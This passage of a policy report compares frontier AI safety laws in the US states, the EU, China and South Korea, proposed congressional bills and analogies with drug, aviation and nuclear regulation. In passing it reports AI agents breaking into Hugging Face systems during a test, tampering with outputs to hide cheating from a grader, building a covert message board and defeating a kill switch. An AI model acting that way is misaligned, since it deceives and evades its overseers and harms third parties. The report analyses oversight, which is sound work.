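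Two of the law's rules address problems with companies' voluntary policies. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework, including one that weakens it, must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can redact details to protect trade secrets or its own security, but it must keep the full text for five years.

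California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy agency could copy a frontier model and use it secretly for years, and the developer might never have to report the theft to the state.

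The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, which has $500 million in revenue. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise may be a bigger deterrent than the fine.

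### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a first version in 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that version with one that closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the change on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

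Illinois followed with SB 315. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to work as a national standard, since developers offer their models in all three states. The table compares the duties of large developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
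| Size of model | More than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Closely follows the other two |
| Security of weights | Framework describes how the developer protects unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" | Framework has to cover cybersecurity |
| Report on a new model | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before deployment, with machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
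| If there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois deadlines and fines come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The New York fines come from a later State Senate bill that quotes the existing penalty clause.

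New York has the tightest rule on timing. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The rule creates a register rather than a licensing system. Officials publish a list of the companies that have filed, and a company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A full year of penalties would come to $365,000, a small sum for a large developer.

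New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit in November, and the Department of Financial Services has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and recommends improvements (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

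These audits should be more useful than the ones in the White House accord, because a court can penalise a company that refuses to be audited. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that commits to little in its framework can pass without having tested its model rigorously.

### China checks content, and South Korea asks for results

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service able to shape opinion or mobilise people. The process, which officials call a filing, works much like a request for approval, because in practice they examine the service before it launches and can hold it back.

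The national standard behind the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that undermines the political system, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer.

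The European and American laws lack numerical pass marks like these, but the marks measure the model's output. Under the standard's cybersecurity provisions, providers should keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, watch for malicious inputs and audit the software they build on. None of the numerical tests measures whether the model can break into someone else's network, so a model that is excellent at hacking could pass if it handled sensitive questions as the authorities wish.

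South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European law. It applies to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The developer has to identify, assess and reduce the risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The law doesn't prescribe adversarial testing, and the developer doesn't need the ministry's consent to release the system. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government said it would not impose any for at least a year.

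### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were testing models on their own premises or through a contractor. The law is weakest on such testing because most of these rules focus on a model's release to customers.

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also suggests that a model isn't on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, report that lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act covers an agent that escapes from a test.

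Article 55 of the EU AI Act can reasonably be read to cover models before release. It requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the reference to development would mean little if development were wholly exempt. But Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of such models excludes those used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore accept the duty for a model it sells but deny that it applies to an experimental one.

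The Hugging Face case shows how much can depend on dates. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says that OpenAI may not have been required to report the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not be covered by the rule.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the day before its agents got into Hugging Face's systems. One of the two models in the test was therefore probably already on the market, which makes a duty to report easier to defend. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the incident, although the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same. Anthropic's earliest incident, in January, involved a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that wasn't released until February.

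The American state laws address internal use more directly. The frameworks required by California must cover it, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York will have the same rule from January.

The California Legislature amended the bill to remove assessments of internal models from the public reports and make these summaries confidential. One reason to keep this information private is that a description of an unreleased model's abilities and weak points would help a thief. But confidentiality also means that only a few officials can notice a bad assessment, and the law gives them no power to stop the company from using the model.

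The definition of a critical safety incident also fits the break-ins poorly. It covers incidents that kill or injure someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Nothing on that scale happened at Hugging Face.

Another clause might apply if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their outputs to hide cheating from an automated grader, and ExploitGym wasn't designed to provoke deception. The state would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could easily dispute.

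California is due to publish annual summaries of incident reports from January 2027, without naming companies. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the state has received any reports. China's Interim Measures don't help either, because they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

The period without strong rules can last for weeks, as it did with Mythos Preview, or indefinitely if the company never releases the model.

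### One model under six laws

The table sets the main rules side by side, as they will stand in 2028 if nobody changes them.

| Jurisdiction | Publish a safety policy | Test the model | Report to the authorities | Get approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Only summaries, in some cases, under the code | Yes, including adversarial tests | Yes: large models, serious incidents and, under the code, a report on each model | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
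| California | Yes | Only as the company's framework promises | Yes: critical incidents and internal-use summaries | No |
| New York | Yes | Only as the company's framework promises | Yes: the same, plus registration | No |
| Illinois | Yes | Only as the framework promises, with a yearly outside audit | Yes: critical incidents and a disclosure statement | No |
| China | No | Yes, mainly of content | Yes, through the filing | In practice, for public services |
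| South Korea | No | A risk assessment, with no set tests | Yes: the results of the assessment | No |

Suppose an American developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Its staff start using the model in February 2028. In April the developer gives access to 50 security firms, some in Europe, and in June it opens the model to everyone outside China.

Before training starts, the developer needs an up-to-date entry in New York's register and a published framework in all three states. It also has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ calculations, and none of these steps involves testing.

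In February, the developer's own framework governs how staff may use the model. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk from that use, it sends confidential summaries to California and New York within about three months. By then, the 50 security firms may already have the model.

In March, the model takes over a simulated company network in half of its test attempts. No American law in the table forbids the developer to go ahead. The developer must follow what its framework says about such a result and summarise the result in its report. That report is due in April, because giving the model to the security firms counts as deployment. Giving the European firms access probably also puts the model on the EU market, so the developer must finish its adversarial testing by April and, if it signed the code, send its report to the AI Office by then. The AI Office can ask questions or order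 changes, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

South Korea's science ministry should receive the risk assessment results in June. Launching the service in China would take longer because officials there would first want to see how the model answers politically sensitive questions. The model's success against the simulated network would not hurt its results on the standard's numerical tests.

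If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the incident rules in California and New York don't apply. A developer that signed the EU's code would have five days to report the theft to the AI Office.

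## Should governments be able to block an insecure model?

No American law would stop the developer in that example from releasing its model. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block the release, but they grant different kinds of power. Under a licensing system, a model stays off the market until officials approve it. Under a power to block, the developer can release the model unless officials step in. The difference matters most when test results are unclear or testing is late, because only licensing would then keep the model off the market by default.

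### Three bills in Congress

The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, with dates from the sponsors' press releases.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
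| Stage | Summary published 19 November | Discussion draft published 2 December | Announced in the Senate 3 December |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Hurdle before release | No binding federal safety standards | The model has to meet standards set by the government | The government has to approve the model |
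| Who can stop a model | The government | The Commerce Secretary | The government |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the original in July, after months of negotiation over an earlier draft. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support that draft, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The July version based a developer's duties on its size, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden state safeguards and given whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The revised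 bill does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked the July bill because it didn't write detailed technical standards into law. Instead, licensed verifiers would judge whether each of the largest developers had an adequate framework for reducing catastrophic risk. That flexibility is useful because cyber tests can go out of date within months. But a verifier could approve a good framework from a company whose latest model is dangerous.

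The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test each model before a company uses it internally and again before release. It is the clearest response to the summer's break-ins, which happened during the companies' own tests. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face would probably have had a claim against OpenAI. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would let it slow a company's research as well as its releases.

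Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but note that most of it would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of the duties would begin in September 2028. By comparison, the best models took eight months, between AISI's April and December results, to go from succeeding in three runs out of ten to succeeding in every run on a harder network. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, and Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". For the first 18 months, though, the Secretary would have to identify such a danger without most of the testing that the bill sets up.

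MONITOR is the only one of the three that creates a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. It would still be a large legal change, because developers can currently decline a government test.

### Narrower powers and broader duties

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was negotiating a separate bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would give AI developers a duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike the three bills in the table, this one would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text and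 still disagreed about who should run the tests.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is not part of those talks, but she published her own principles in October. Under them, NIST would set standards, government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who would divide the testing by subject. The aide said tests involving biological and nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Cantwell hasn't decided how to enforce the principles, so they don't yet include a power to block a model.

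Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would grant a much narrower power. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

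Ordinary cybercrime would rarely meet that test. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware example, the expected loss without AI was about $102 million a year, so a model that made it five times worse would still be far below the threshold. The requirement that the risk be "imminent" is even harder to meet, because a model that can break into hospitals poses no imminent risk until somebody plans to use it that way. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The June export controls give that argument some support, since the government didn't have to show a risk above that threshold before restricting Fable 5. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", but the company has an obvious interest in a stricter test, since its product was off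 the market for almost three weeks.

Other bills aim to stop a model after something goes wrong. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a House bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The government could order a shutdown, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Such a legal duty would have some value, given that OpenAI's own kill switch failed in September, but it can't ensure that a stolen copy or an open-weight model is shut down.

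In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory Energy Department tests for advanced models before they reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Proposed rules in Australia would also make evaluations mandatory. Australia has no leading developer, so its main leverage would be access to its market.

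None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help bills with mostly Democratic sponsors. Those bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves.

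### The case for a power to block

OpenAI has rated three of its models Critical for cybersecurity, decided each time that its safeguards were good enough, and released all three, one of them only to approved specialists. It may have been right every time, but the hospitals and software maintainers who would suffer from a mistake had no part in the decision, and OpenAI earned money from going ahead. Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards, with independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment.

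A law that lets governments block insecure models is meant for developers that would otherwise release them. Opponents can point out that companies do hold models back, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to, but that is evidence about only one decision at one company. Anthropic weakened its promises on the grounds that careful companies fall behind careless ones, which is also an argument for a rule that binds them all.

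Supporters also argue that some harm can't be undone, most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights. The argument is weaker for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can withdraw it or tighten its filters, though withdrawing it doesn't return stolen data or repair a damaged power grid. On this reasoning, the government should be most willing to block the release of weights.

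Another argument for a formal power to block models is that officials can already restrict them using laws made for other purposes. In June the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5, which cut off everyone, including defenders, over an exploit that weaker models could also write. A law written for AI models could require officials to compare a model with what attackers already have, restrict only the dangerous function, and give the company a hearing. These limits are probably the best reason for people who distrust government to support a formal power. They could fairly insist that the law also limit the use of export controls against models, since otherwise officials would have both powers.

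Liability might encourage some of the same caution without requiring officials to predict anything, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for risks beforehand. But lawsuits work poorly when the harm is larger than the company can pay for, or when a victim can't prove which model the attacker used. Liability is therefore useful alongside a power to block models, but wouldn't adequately replace that power in the worst cases.

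### The case against

The most direct drawback of blocking a model is that it delays defenders, who need strong models too. A bill that has since been blocked would have given reviewers access to a model 45 days before its release. Project Glasswing had been running for 45 days when Anthropic reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A rule that made those partners wait would have postponed all of that work, while attackers kept using the tools they had.

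The best policy is to let trusted defenders use the model while officials decide whether to allow its public release. A law could treat limited and general access as separate steps, with a short review for the first. Large software makers would still get most of the benefit, but small firms and hospitals would have to wait, as they already do when companies restrict their strongest models.

A second objection is that the tests are too weak to justify legal consequences. Suppose a regulator blocked any model that took over a test network in at least half of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be blocked by chance about 37% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would pass about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, these error rates would fall to about 3% and 2%. This part of the problem is cheap to fix, since 100 attempts would cost about $17,000 at the median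 cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

More attempts don't remove the other doubts about cyber tests, but companies face the same doubts when they decide whether to release a model. Someone has to make that decision on the evidence available. Under a licensing law, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, while a power to block requires the government to show that it isn't. As long as measurement is this poor, the burden of proof will settle many of the hard cases, so legislators should choose deliberately who bears it.

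A power to test models is also of little use without enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a June blueprint on these grounds. The blueprint required CAISI to evaluate models before release but didn't let it block them, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A power to block would not solve this by itself, because an overworked CAISI would still let models through by default. Under a licensing system, the same staff shortage would delay safe models. In either case, Congress would have to pay for enough testers, and the government would be competing with AI companies to hire them.

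The burden would fall hardest on small developers, for whom a team of lawyers and evaluators is a large expense. Size thresholds like those in the July FRONTIER Act reduce this cost, but they leave a gap because a small company could train a model specifically for hacking. A quick screening test for cyber ability, with full review only for models that score well, would be a better measure of danger than revenue.

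Political misuse is harder to prevent. A president who can block a product worth billions can use that power to reward donors and punish critics. The concern is real, because this year the White House asked companies to keep models from British testers and moved to bring CAISI's staff under its own direction. The usual protections are published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and an appeal to a court. The Senate negotiators' plan includes an appeal, and Jacobs promises "due process" in SAFE. But courts may be slow. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two months, so a company could win its case after the model had lost most of its commercial value. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, and some of the evidence would be classified.

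An independent agency would be safer than one that reports to the White House. SAFE and the other two bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. Outside verifiers, as in FRONTIER and MONITOR, would make it harder for officials to invent a bad result, but the verifiers would have their own conflict of interest if the developers choose and pay them.

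Finally, a US law can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights. If a foreign model of equal ability is already free to download, blocking an American one mainly harms American defenders. This objection is strong only when the two models are equally capable. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in cyber ability when CAISI and AISI tested it, so holding back a leading American model would still deny attackers some capability. Officials could assess uplift, as developers do, and block a model only for what it adds to the tools already available. They could then block fewer models as open ones caught up, and each block would allow limited time to fix flaws.

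### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Supporters of a licence often point out that other dangerous products need one. In the US, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective. The standard example of what this review can prevent is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe, around 1960. The American manufacturer pressed for approval, but an FDA reviewer kept asking for more data, and the drug never went on general sale in the US.

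The comparison with FDA drug approval works in part because the seller has to produce the evidence and an official with no stake in sales judges it. The FDA also lets some seriously ill patients use a medicine before approval, which is a precedent for early access to a model. But drug trials can compare patients who take the medicine with patients who don't, and this has no clear equivalent for models. A model can also become more capable after testing if someone writes better software for it, and attackers can use the test results to find ways around its defenses. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months, after years of trials, and a frontier model could be obsolete by then.

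Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after letting the company's own employees do much of the checking. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft around the world, and it didn't return to service in the US until late 2020. The case supports using testers who are independent of the developer. It also shows that approval can be wrong, so a regulator needs the power to stop a product after release and incident reports to know when to do so.

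Aviation authorities can judge a type of aircraft from millions of flights, though, while AI testers may have a dozen runs of a model that will be replaced within months. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of a type, but they can't withdraw every copy of an open-weight model.

Nuclear power regulation is the best analogy for regulating internal deployment. An operator needs a licence to run a reactor, even if it hasn't sold any electricity, because the danger begins when the reactor starts. The US regulator also stations its own inspectors at operating plants, much as SAFE would place evaluators inside AI companies. Inspectors who are there every day can notice things that a test before release would miss, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents built over several weeks. They may also grow too friendly with the people they watch, which is a reason to rotate them.

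The comparison with reactors fails because AI models are developed faster, are less well understood, and can be copied. A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, so a review lasting years is expensive but possible. Engineers understand how reactors fail well enough to calculate many of the risks, and a thief can't steal a working copy of one.

A framework proposed in November is modelled on nuclear and biosafety levels. Biologists grade laboratories from 1 to 4 and handle the most dangerous organisms only in the most secure ones. The framework would tie containment to an AI model's abilities from the research stage onwards, much as OpenAI's and Google's policies already try to do. A government could then stop a company from running a model in a weakly protected building without banning the model itself. But a developer finds out what a model can do only by training it, whereas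 a biologist usually knows which organism is involved before choosing a laboratory. The company would therefore have to choose its level from a forecast, and a cautious regulator would make it prepare for a more capable model than it expected.
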